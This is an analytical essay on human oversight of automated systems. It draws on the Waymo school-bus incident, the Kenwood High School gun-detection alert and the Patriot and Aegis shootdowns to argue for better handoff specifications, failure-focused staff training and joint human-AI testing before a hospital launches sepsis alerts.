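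NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) uses video to describe how a Waymo car passed a school bus that was loading students. Three cars first overtook the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo then sent a question to an agent in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the lane beside the Waymo before the agent answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

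The Board released these facts in March 2026 as preliminary, without determining a probable cause, and they don't explain why the agent was wrong. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence played a part, but neither looks likely from the public information. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres, far less than the time the stop arms were out, although a median doesn't rule out a bad connection in this case. The agents without US licences work overseas, and this agent was in Michigan. Five human drivers at the scene also passed the bus, so the agent may have made an ordinary human error.

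Whatever the investigators conclude, the question could have been worded better. It combined two facts, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a "No" could mean that either was false. It also left out what the car would do next. A better prompt would show live video of the bus, mark the lights and stop arms that the software may have detected, and include a warning such as "If you answer no, the car will pass the bus." It would also offer "I can't tell" as an answer, and the car would stay stopped until somebody could tell.

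The two possible errors also have very different consequences. The car waits a little longer if the agent wrongly says the signals are active, but it may hit a child who is crossing to the bus if the agent wrongly says they aren't. So it makes sense to accept a "yes" from one agent but require a second agent to confirm a "no".

Waymo had already recalled its software over school buses. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, cars that had stopped for a bus sometimes moved off before the bus had switched off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. All the affected cars had received the update before the Austin case. In Austin, however, the car stopped correctly and then moved because of the agent's answer. A software repair can't prevent this if one mistaken reply can still make the car move.

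In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents came after Waymo said the update was complete (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six. Waymo replied that it had received no citation involving a school bus since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and issues one.

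### Who has the final say

Waymo describes its agents' answers as advice that the car can reject. Every company that replied to Markey's office gave a similar assurance, and Zoox, another robotaxi company, said its car would not act on guidance that conflicted with reality. The Austin car, however, did act on such guidance. This weakness is predictable because a car requests help when its software can't resolve a question alone, so it has little basis for rejecting the reply. The agent may also answer less carefully, assuming the car will ignore a mistake.

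A rule for combining the two judgements works better than a general right to reject advice. Suppose the software puts the chance that the bus's signals are active at 90%, and agents answer such questions correctly 97% of the time, whichever answer is right. If the agent says "no", the chance that the signals are active after all is

*(0.90 × 0.03) ÷ (0.90 × 0.03 + 0.10 × 0.97) = 22%*

The numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that the agent and the software make mistakes independently. But even after a very reliable agent answers "no", there is still more than a one-in-five chance that the car is about to pass a loading bus illegally, so the car should wait, ask again or get a second opinion. If the software had put the chance at 50%, the same "no" would have reduced it to 3%. The designer has to decide in advance how low the chance must be before the car may move.

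The people nearest the problem may also lack the authority to fix it. San Francisco's first responders faced stalled cars, and nobody answered the hotline. City officials told the hearing that removing the cars was not their job, and Waymo agreed that it relied on first responders too much. But until Waymo's own staff can reach a blocked street quickly, someone at the scene needs permission to move the car and a way to do it.

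### A cancelled alarm that still brought the police

Kenwood High School is part of Baltimore County Public Schools in Maryland, which uses software called Omnilert to search its camera images for guns. The software sends each alert to trained staff in the central safety office, who call the police if they validate it. If they cancel it, nothing more should happen. Principals and other staff get the same notifications, but only to keep them informed.

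On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside the school with a bag of Doritos after football practice. The times come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issues an alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 pm | Two school safety managers and a police department facilitator review the alert and cancel it |
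| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Police arrived 17 minutes after the people responsible for assessing the alert had dismissed it. Officers surrounded Allen with their guns drawn and ordered him to the ground, GovTech reported.

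Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated how this happened, and The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, described the findings. Five people from the school system and ten from the police had received the notification. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. On a phone, zooming in on the student's hand could make a user overlook the message that cancelled the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to contact the safety staff, and hearing from police that they had cleared the school grounds.

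The cancellation probably reached the phone, but the person didn't see it in time. The office couldn't know this, because nobody had to acknowledge the message. The school's police officer and the precinct then passed on a report of a weapon, and neither step included a check on whether the alert was still open. Each person could reasonably have believed they were helping in an emergency.

The school system and the vendor both said that the technology had worked as intended. This is fair for the detector and the first review, since the software flagged an object for people to check and they rejected it within two minutes. But the school system had also chosen to send unreviewed alerts to people who had no part in the review and could call the police. If the alert system includes that arrangement, it failed, and the later promise to remind staff of the protocol is an implicit admission of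 this.

The inspector general also found that the software showed no racial bias, because it looks at moving objects and does not consider race or gender. It had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand. Allen is Black, and his grandfather still believes that bias played a part, including in the principal's decision to report him. Software can be biased even if race is not an input, as the care-management tool that underrated Black patients' needs showed. A better test would compare how often the software wrongly flags students of different groups, and how often staff then call the police.

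The report recommends that the safety office reconsider how many people receive alerts, that staff view them in the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and that training take place twice a year. Investigators could not confirm that principals had attended the original training, because the school system did not provide attendance logs.

The number of recipients matters because nearly all the alerts are false or harmless, and each extra recipient is another person who may act on one after the office has dismissed it. Omnilert had sent thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police.

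The simplest fix would be to withhold the awareness notifications until the reviewers have decided. At Kenwood, this would have meant a two-minute wait and kept the picture off the principal's phone. The drawback is that, if the gun were real, the principal would lose two minutes in which to lock the doors. A school that wants the early warning can send the first notice immediately, but the notice should open a page that always shows the current status in large type above the picture. The notice should also include exact instructions for the principal to follow during the review, and whom to call before contacting the police.

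### Writing the handoff down

A handoff specification fits on one page and names the trigger, the recipient, the deadline, the message contents, the default action if nobody answers, and the message that closes the case. The example, for a hospital's sepsis alerts, is invented.

| Item | What to specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The exact condition that starts the handoff | The score passes the hospital's threshold, and the patient is not already receiving treatment for sepsis |
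| Recipient | One person on duty, and who comes next | The patient's nurse, then the nurse in charge, then the duty doctor |
| Deadline | Time to acknowledge and time to act | Each person has 5 minutes to acknowledge; whoever does so assesses the patient within 20 minutes |
| Contents | The decision needed, the evidence and its age, and anything missing | "Does this patient need a sepsis assessment by a doctor?", with the latest readings, the time of each, and any overdue blood results |
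| Default action | What happens if nobody answers | After 15 minutes, the switchboard sends the rapid response team to the bed |
| Closing message | Who learns the outcome, and how they confirm it | The decision replaces the alert on every device that received it; anyone who had begun to act must acknowledge it |

The deadlines should come from working backwards. Suppose the hospital wants any patient who needs antibiotics to get them within 60 minutes of the alert. If the assessment takes up to 20 minutes and prescribing and giving the drug takes 25, then

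*time left to find someone = 60 − 20 − 25 = 15 minutes*

This allows three people five minutes each. If the hospital's logs show that the slowest 5% of night-shift nurses take nine minutes to acknowledge an alert, many night alerts will pass to the next person. The hospital would then need more night staff or an earlier trigger, and shortening the deadline without either change would not help.

The recipient should be a named person on the current rota, because a message to a whole team lets each member assume someone else has answered. That person also needs the authority to act on the alert. If the nurse can't order a blood test, the specification has to list who can, and the 20 minutes have to include the time to reach them.

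The default action must not depend on the people who have just failed to answer, and it needs a limit. If the rapid response team can attend four patients an hour and a laboratory fault sets off 30 alerts, sending the team to every bed would fail as badly as the queue did in San Francisco. The hospital can specify that when more than six alerts are open, the nurse in charge calls in extra staff, someone checks the data feed for a common cause, and the team sees the sickest patients first.

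The closing message has to go to everyone who received the alert, including people outside the organisation. If the nurse finds that the patient is well, a doctor already on the way needs to know, and should confirm receipt of the message. If no confirmation comes within two minutes, the nurse phones the doctor.

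## Training staff to recognise the system's failures

A handoff specification sets out what a nurse should do about an alert and how quickly, but not how to recognise a wrong alert. When a system arrives, the supplier usually teaches staff to operate it, for example to acknowledge an alert or enter a missing value. The employer may add a general course on AI, which teaches that models learn from past records, can be biased and can generate fluent but false text. A nurse can do well in both courses and still not know that this hospital's sepsis scores are too low when blood results arrive late. The supplier wrote its course before anyone had tested the system on the ward, and the general course isn't about any particular product, so someone at the hospital has to write a separate course on how this system fails with local patients.

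General courses are still useful. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that people make better decisions about when to rely on AI if they know how it works and what its limits are. It also asks what a benchmark accuracy of 85% means to an everyday user, and a nurse could ask the same about an AUROC of 0.85.

The evidence on general courses is mixed. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson in AI literacy improved how students used a language model in a science task. But it cites a 2025 preprint in which a short course did not reduce people's reliance on wrong ChatGPT recommendations, and 20 hours of AI training did not protect the physicians in Pakistan from planted errors.

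### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest account of the crews' training. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and later led the Army's efforts to keep Patriot operators vigilant.

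Patriot's radar tracks each object in the air, and its software classifies the object by its position, speed, electronic emissions and reply to a coded "friend or foe" signal. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the launch. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

The engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar would be a target. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. In early studies, Hawley found Patriot's software too "brittle" for this, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use the automatic mode.

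In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to direct each interception, so crews switched to automatic mode. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came home confident in the system. In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper warning of the danger but failed to persuade the people who developed the system and its training. The Army then cut operator training and staffed its crews with less experienced people. By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, its official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

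On 23 March 2003, Patriot's software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The operators, who had about a minute to decide, fired in self-defence and killed both of the Tornado's crew. *Machine Failing*, Ding's study of software in military accidents, notes that operational testing had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody had corrected the fault or included it in the operators' training.

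After the shootdown, commanders kept launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before the system fired. About a week later, interference between radars produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only meant to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile searched for a target that did not exist, found a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot. According to Hawley, the tactical director either did not know what the order would do or forgot it under pressure. The standby rule had created a new failure mode even though the software had not changed, so staff need training on new procedures too.

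Hawley counts these as two of 11 engagements. Ding counts three friendly fire incidents and 12 engagements, including an incident in which a US F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery after the battery's radar locked on to the plane. Either count gives a very high error rate for a weapon that crews had learned to trust without question.

The Army's board of inquiry criticised training that relied on "rote drills" over critical thinking. Crews had practised fixed procedures until they qualified for the rota, and Hawley thought this made them as brittle as the software. The board also recommended reprimanding the tactical director, who had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unjust because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a series of human and machine failures. It found that the friend-or-foe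 equipment had performed poorly and could not explain why nobody had fixed the problem, which was already known from training exercises.

Afterwards the Army accepted that the system could be wrong and added checks before firing. It put similar incidents into its training and taught operators how to query the system's classifications. But when Hawley wrote in 2017, courses were not much longer, and the Army still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley had also come to doubt that any amount of training could make people reliable supervisors of a system that rarely requires intervention.

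Ding argues that better operators could not have reduced the risk much, because they had so little time and information. He blames a development process in which soldiers tried the system only when it was too late to change the design. His argument is persuasive for the Tornado but less so for the F-18, where the person who gave the fatal order could have learned what the order would do.

Patriot's software followed written rules and was not data-driven. Engineers can read such rules to work out some failures in advance, but they have to find most of a learned system's failures by testing, and retraining can change those failures. An up-to-date list of local failures is therefore more important for a learned system. The Army's other mistakes, such as training by rote and leaving a known fault out of the course, would do the same damage with either kind of system.

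### How the Navy used a similar system

The US Navy's Aegis system also tracks aircraft and missiles and can fire by itself, but Kahn and colleagues describe it being used differently. Crews can turn on its automatic functions one at a time, such as querying an aircraft, assigning it an identity or firing. Several qualified sailors help identify an object, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual gave crews a warning they could act on, because it named both a failure and a response. It said the friend-or-foe equipment might be faulty and told them to send aircraft to look at any contact that did not reply.

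The same manual told crews to assume that the contact was an enemy if time was short. Aegis has had a worse disaster than Patriot. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian boats, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Aegis had correctly shown the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them like an attacking fighter. Kahn and colleagues conclude that even people who have learned to be sceptical of a system can misread it under extreme stress.

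The crew's scepticism may have contributed little to the mistake. According to Ding, the display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitude readings and calculate the change in their heads or on paper. An engineer with combat experience had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the 1970s. One reconstruction suggests that Aegis gave the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a US Navy plane that was landing, so anyone who asked about the old number would have been told that the aircraft was descending.

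The manual came out three years after the *Vincennes* disaster, so it isn't evidence of what the crew had learned. A few accidents in different wars also don't establish that the Navy's training was better. The Navy's practice of teaching specific faults is worth copying, but the *Vincennes* crew also needed a better display.

### Practising with failures

Two experiments in Berlin tested whether people check a system more carefully after seeing it fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey published one in 2008, in which 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Some received wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that the aid might fail. Those who had experienced wrong diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they checked no more than the others when the aid reported no fault. The researchers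 warned that such training might not remove the risk completely.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), then tested the opposite failure, in which the aid misses a fault. Engineering students supervised the life support of a simulated spacecraft, with an aid that raised an alarm when something broke. The researchers told all of them that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid missed two of ten faults for half the students and none for the rest. In the 100-minute test, it handled 11 of 14 faults correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

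| | Practised with missed faults | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Information requests per minute while no alarm was on | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second | 18% | 22% |

A warning alone had very little effect, as Skitka and colleagues had found with instructions to verify. By the second missed fault, the warned students had caught up because they had learned the same lesson from the first, but in a hospital that first missed fault would involve a real patient.

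Practising with faults that the aid missed did not make students less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. Of the 23 students whose results counted, 74% followed the wrong diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. Most of those who followed it had not checked it fully, but about a fifth had looked up all the information they needed to see that it was wrong. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function the system performs. It should also teach people what the evidence means, since some students looked at it and still followed the aid.

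The groups were small, the test came straight after training, and the aid failed far more often than a good commercial system would. The results therefore don't show whether the benefit would last through months of ordinary work. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training cannot prevent automation bias, even in experts. The Berlin experiments are compatible with these findings, because practice with failures reduced some errors but did not eliminate them.

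Researchers have also tried teaching people where a language model fails. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people whether they would use a model to answer each of 20 questions. The researchers then taught the participants descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and asked about the same questions again. Eighteen became better at predicting when the model would fail.

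The results varied widely by subject. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. The researchers think people applied the descriptions to questions they did not fit. The declines suggest that a vague description of a failure can do harm. The study had no control group, and the participants were doctoral students and their friends, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

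An earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues taught people the same descriptions and found no improvement in the answers they gave with the model's help. Stringham and colleagues point out that a person can know the model is probably wrong and still not know the right answer. Staff in that position need someone to ask.

Showing staff errors in training can also make them trust the system too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes studies in which clinicians' trust fell sharply after they saw a system make mistakes, even though it was performing as well as expected. If half the practice cases contain errors, the trainer has to tell staff how rare errors are on the ward.

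### A syllabus for one system

A hospital that has finished its silent trial of sepsis alerts needs to train staff before introducing them. The course needs a one-page list of known failures, a set of real local errors, practice working without the system, a handoff drill and a pass mark.

**The list.** The trial will have produced more errors than anyone can remember, so the hospital has to look for patterns worth teaching. Stringham and colleagues use two measures:

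*coverage = errors that fit the pattern ÷ all errors*

*error ratio = errors that fit the pattern ÷ correct outputs that fit it*

In an invented trial with 300 cases of sepsis, the system missed 100 and caught 200, an overall error ratio of 0.5.

| Pattern | Missed | Caught | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blood count in the past six hours | 36 | 24 | 36% | 1.5 |
| Patient under 35 | 14 | 10 | 14% | 1.4 |
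| Transferred from another hospital | 12 | 20 | 12% | 0.6 |
| Admitted at a weekend | 28 | 58 | 28% | 0.48 |

The first two patterns belong on the list. If no patient fits both, they cover half of all the misses. Weekend admissions account for more than a quarter of the misses, but the system does no worse on them than on other patients, so teaching staff to watch for this pattern would waste their attention. The figure for transfers is only slightly above average and could easily be due to chance.

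Stronger systems may have fewer failure patterns that staff can be taught to recognise. On a set of school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found five topics on which GPT-3.5 had an error ratio of at least 0.5, and these accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one such topic, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors. Staff should therefore know how many errors fit none of the patterns they are taught, or they may stop checking patients who don't match one.

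Each entry needs a sign that staff can see and an action they can take:

| Failure | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Score too low because blood results are missing or old | The last blood count is more than six hours old | Ignore a low score and assess the patient at the bedside |
| Sepsis missed in younger patients | The patient is under 35 and has a fever or fast pulse | Use the paper sepsis checklist, whatever the score |
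| False alert after surgery | The operation was less than 24 hours ago | Examine the patient and the wound before calling a doctor |
| Faulty laboratory data raise many scores at once | Three or more alerts within ten minutes on one ward | Phone the laboratory and tell the nurse in charge |

Engineers may know about a failure that never reaches such a list. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to stop a Scud that killed 28 US soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, because a timing error had grown while its computer ran without a restart. According to Ding, specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long. If a one-page list had included a maximum running time, crews could have restarted the computer within that limit until the patch arrived.

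Trainees work through real local cases from the silent trial, with the names removed. They assess each patient first, then see the system's score, decide what to do and learn what happened. The cases must include both missed sepsis and false alerts, because practice with one kind of failure may not help with the other. They must also include plenty of correct outputs. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, also recommends a first assessment without AI, along with simulations that include deliberately wrong advice and a "time-out" to reconsider the diagnosis when the system's output conflicts with the patient's condition. The recommendations are sensible, but the review did not test them.

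Nurses who only respond to alerts will get worse at spotting sepsis themselves, so they need practice without the system. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Ultrasound* recommends training that maintains manual skills for the same reason. Each nurse could assess a few patients a month without seeing the system's score, while a colleague watches the alerts so that no patient loses protection. The hospital should schedule this for quiet periods at first and busier ones later. Bainbridge argued that someone taking over from automation needs a lighter workload than usual, but a real failure may not allow that.

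In the handoff drill, staff practise the written handoff on the ward with their usual devices. In one version the patient's nurse does not answer, and in another the nurse cancels the alert when a doctor is already on the way. A third starts with 30 alerts at once. The trainer should ask everyone who gives an instruction what the system or the next person will do as a result. Asking this would have exposed the misunderstanding about the Patriot launchers.

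A trainee who rejects every output catches every error, so the hospital needs one pass mark for errors caught and another for correct outputs wrongly rejected. If the hospital wants staff who catch 90% of errors and requires trainees to catch at least 80% of those in the test, the number of test cases also affects how reliably the test identifies them.

| Errors in the test | Pass mark | Chance that someone who catches 60% passes | Chance that someone who catches 90% fails |
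|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 17% | 7% |
| 20 | 16 | 5% | 4% |

A test with ten errors would pass one in six of the weaker reviewers. The test cases should be new to the trainees. Anyone who fails needs more practice on the kind of error they missed, because retaking the same test mainly measures memory. Passing shows only that a person can recognise the errors when looking for them, so the hospital still has to test staff and system together before launch.

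The list will go out of date. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering quiz questions with AI, recommends showing users, as they work, where the AI has succeeded and failed, instead of relying on a fixed summary from before launch. The hospital can add new failures to the page each month and repeat the relevant part of the course whenever the supplier changes the model or the hospital changes the alert threshold.

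### Who needs the course

Everyone who can act on an alert, or change how others act on it, needs at least part of the course. Night and agency staff need all of it because they often have fewer colleagues to ask. A hospital that trains people only on weekday afternoons will miss many of them, and an attendance record by shift would show the gap. At Kenwood High School, investigators could not establish whether principals had attended the training.

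Managers need the list of failures and the practice cases because they decide how many alerts each nurse handles and whether a slow, careful check counts as poor performance. Trying the cases will teach them how long a proper check takes. Managers who can give orders during an incident, like the tactical director whose order led to the loss of the F-18, also need the handoff drill.

People who only receive forwarded alerts need just ten minutes of training and a card. The card should explain what the alert means, how often such alerts are false, where to check whether someone has cancelled it, and whom to phone before doing anything else. An employer that can't provide this training should stop sending these people the alerts.

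### What training cannot fix

Training improves only the checks that staff have time to make. If errors are spread evenly across the cases,

*share of errors caught = share of cases checked × share of errors caught when checking*

If staff have time to check a third of the cases and catch half the errors in those they check, they catch 17% of all errors. A very good course that raises their catch rate to 80% would bring the total to 27%, while enough time to check every case would bring it to 50% without any training. The list of failures can help staff choose which third to check, but it doesn't give them more time.

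Training cannot teach staff to recognise a failure that leaves no sign on the screen, such as a mix-up of two patients' blood results that affects both the chart and the score. The hospital has to get the supplier to correct such a failure, add an automatic check or stop using the system for the patients it affects.

In August 2017, the US Navy destroyer USS *John S. McCain* turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Investigators found that the crew had too little sleep and too little training on the ship's touch-screen navigation system. The system also let sailors at different stations take control of steering and thrust, and its fault messages were hard to interpret. The documentation was so poor that more training might not have helped much. The captain did not understand some of the automatic functions and had got used to running the system in a backup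 mode that removed safeguards. The Navy dismissed the ship's top officers, but according to Ding, nobody held the organisations that developed the software to account.

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this pattern the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the operator of an automated system similarly absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened. Her main cases were the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. The *Vincennes* case also fits the pattern. By Ding's count, the official report refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA, the company that developed Aegis.

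Operators can also be at fault. Rafaela Vasquez was looking away from the road in Tempe, and Elish's argument doesn't excuse that. But it shows how training can make matters worse for staff. If a hospital tells nurses to watch for a known fault instead of fixing it, the training attendance sheet becomes evidence against the next nurse who misses it.

Before blaming anyone, the hospital can give the same case to several trained colleagues, with the same screen, workload and time to decide, without telling them that the original decision was wrong. If most of them make the same mistake, another training course is unlikely to prevent it.

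## Testing staff and system together and deciding whether to launch

By this point a hospital may know how often its sepsis system errs and how well its nurses recognise those errors in a training test. It still doesn't know how well the nurses will perform with the system on the ward, because that depends largely on what they do when they disagree with it, which neither score measures.

Suppose the system and a group of nurses separately assess the same 1,000 patients:

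| | Nurses right | Nurses wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System right | 800 | 100 | 900 |
| System wrong | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

The system is right 90% of the time and the nurses 88%. If nobody changes an answer they agree on, their joint accuracy depends on how the 180 disagreements are resolved.

| How the nurses settle disagreements | Right out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
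| They always pick the right answer | 980 |
| They pick the right answer three times in four | 935 |
| They follow the system nine times in ten | 898 |
| They always pick the wrong answer | 800 |

The same two scores are therefore compatible with a joint result from 80% to 98%. Nurses who follow the system nine times in ten do slightly worse than the system alone, although on their own they were right about 80 of the 100 patients the system got wrong.

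### Joint Activity Testing

In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), who work on human-machine systems at Ohio State University, describe Joint Activity Testing, a method for directly measuring how well staff and system perform together. Staff work through increasingly hard cases from their own field, chosen so that the system does well on some, moderately on others and badly on the rest. The testers report how people did at each level of system performance, because a single average would hide the worst cases.

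In their largest test, published in the journal npj Digital Medicine in June 2025, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. The researchers compared four set-ups: no AI, a predicted percentage risk that the patient would need emergency attention, marks on the relevant data in the patient's vital signs, and both the prediction and the marks.

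Participants did better when they were more concerned about patients heading for an emergency and less concerned about the others. Compared with working without AI, they did 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

A score can fall by more than 100% if it measures a gap between two averages. For example, if nurses without AI rate their concern at 7 on average for emergency patients and 4 for patients who are safe, the gap is 3 points. A result 60% better would be a gap of 4.8, and one 110% worse would be a gap of −0.3, meaning the nurses were slightly more concerned about the safe patients.

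Performance fell in cases that the algorithm struggled with but nurses without AI assessed easily. The nurses and the algorithm had complementary strengths on paper, but participants misjudged these patients when shown a misleading prediction. Further analysis suggested that participants were still trying to tell when the AI was wrong but could not do so reliably, and that they had not knowingly left the decision to the software. If that is right, telling staff to concentrate harder will not fix much.

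Adding the marks to the prediction made no significant difference. Marks alone had a similar but weaker effect in both directions. Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) concludes that explanations are not a dependable remedy. This agrees with the experiment in which highlighted X-rays did little to protect clinicians from a biased model.

These results are not a reliable guide to the size of the losses on a hospital ward. Nearly all the participants were students, and the 12 licensed nurses were too few to show how much experience protects against being misled. Participants judged only records, whereas a ward nurse can also see that a patient is grey and sweating. The percentages describe the two ends of the range, so they don't measure how often a system in use would mislead anyone that badly. The researchers also have a stake in the method because they are writing software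 and a guide for it. But the same pattern appeared among radiologists and physicians, and this experiment had far more participants than those studies did.

Morey and colleagues hold that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from a system's mistakes. In the mammography experiment, experience gave partial protection. A hospital need not choose between these findings if it includes its own senior staff in the test.

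### Running a joint test in one hospital

The testers take their cases from the silent trial, because the hospital already knows what the system produced for each patient and what happened afterwards. They sort the cases by how wrong the system was. They should include patients whom staff normally find easy, because a bad score can do unexpected damage in those cases.

Each nurse assesses some patients with the system and others without it. The testers swap the two sets between nurses, so every patient is assessed both ways but no nurse sees the same patient twice. The screens, the time allowed and the interruptions should match those of an ordinary shift. If 20 nurses assess 30 patients each, half of them with the system, the test produces 600 assessments. Dividing these equally among three levels of system performance gives each level 100 assessments with the system and 100 without. The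 margin of error on 100 assessments is about ten percentage points, and somewhat more here because several nurses assess the same patients.

Invented results might look like this:

| System's output | Share of patients on the ward | Correct without the system | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 80% | 92% |
| Somewhat wrong | 7% | 80% | 74% |
| Badly wrong | 3% | 85% | 45% |

When each row is weighted by how common it is on the ward, accuracy rises from 80% to 89%. In 10,000 patients, the system leads to 1,080 more correct assessments in the top row and 162 fewer in the other two rows combined, with the bottom row accounting for 120 of those lost.

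The hospital should first look for a cause that the patients in the bottom row share, since that row alone doesn't justify rejecting the system and the average alone doesn't justify launching it. If most of the bad scores come from missing blood results, the supplier can make the system withhold its score until the results arrive, and nurses would then assess these patients about as well as they did before. If the patients have nothing visible in common, the hospital has to weigh 1,080 better decisions against 162 worse ones. Launching could then do more harm than good, because the better decisions might mostly spare well patients a check while the worse ones might be missed cases of sepsis.

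Every such repair needs another test. Morey and colleagues warn against relying on patches, because no test finds every weakness and a patch can introduce a new one. They would rather evaluations helped people recognise and recover from failures that nobody predicted. A hospital can measure how well staff do this by testing them on a few kinds of error that the training course left out.

Joint tests cost more and take longer than software tests. They also require someone who knows how to design them, and a small clinic may not have such a person. Clinics that buy the same product could share a set of test cases, as long as each adds some of its own.

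### How many errors staff have to catch

A joint test of this size shows where people go wrong, but 100 assessments are too few to show that a miss is rare. For that, the hospital can use seeded cases. If staff miss a share *m* of the errors planted in them, the chance that they catch all *n* is

*(1 − m)ⁿ*

Suppose the hospital wants to show that staff miss fewer than 5% of errors. If they missed 5%, their chance of catching every planted error would be 0.95⁵⁸ = 5.1% in a test with 58 errors and 0.95⁵⁹ = 4.8% in a test with 59. So the hospital needs to plant at least 59 errors. If staff catch them all, it can say with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 5% of errors like those.

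If they miss one of the 59, the true rate could be almost 8%. To support the 5% claim with one miss, the test needs 93 errors, and with two misses it needs 124. The larger tests are also fairer to good staff:

| Planted errors | Misses allowed | Chance that staff who miss 1% pass |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% |

A team that misses only one error in a hundred would fail the smallest test nearly half the time. The manager would then be tempted to plant another 34 errors, for a total of 93, and pass the team if it caught all 34. With that second chance, a team that really misses 5% of errors would pass about 7.5% of the time, so the hospital could no longer claim 95% confidence. The hospital should choose the size of the test and the number of misses allowed before testing starts.

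The claim applies only to the kinds of error tested. If the 59 errors include about 15 of each of four kinds and staff catch every one, the miss rate for any single kind could still be as high as 18%. Wrong flags and missing flags need separate counts in any case. The figure is also an average over the staff tested, so it can be low even if one nurse in a team of twenty misses a third of the errors.

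Planted errors must be rare, or staff will look harder than they normally do. If one output in 20 is wrong, the test needs 1,180 cases to include the 59 errors. At three minutes a case, that takes 59 hours, or about three hours for each of 20 nurses. The system's real error rate may be lower still, in which case even this test would overstate how well staff catch errors.

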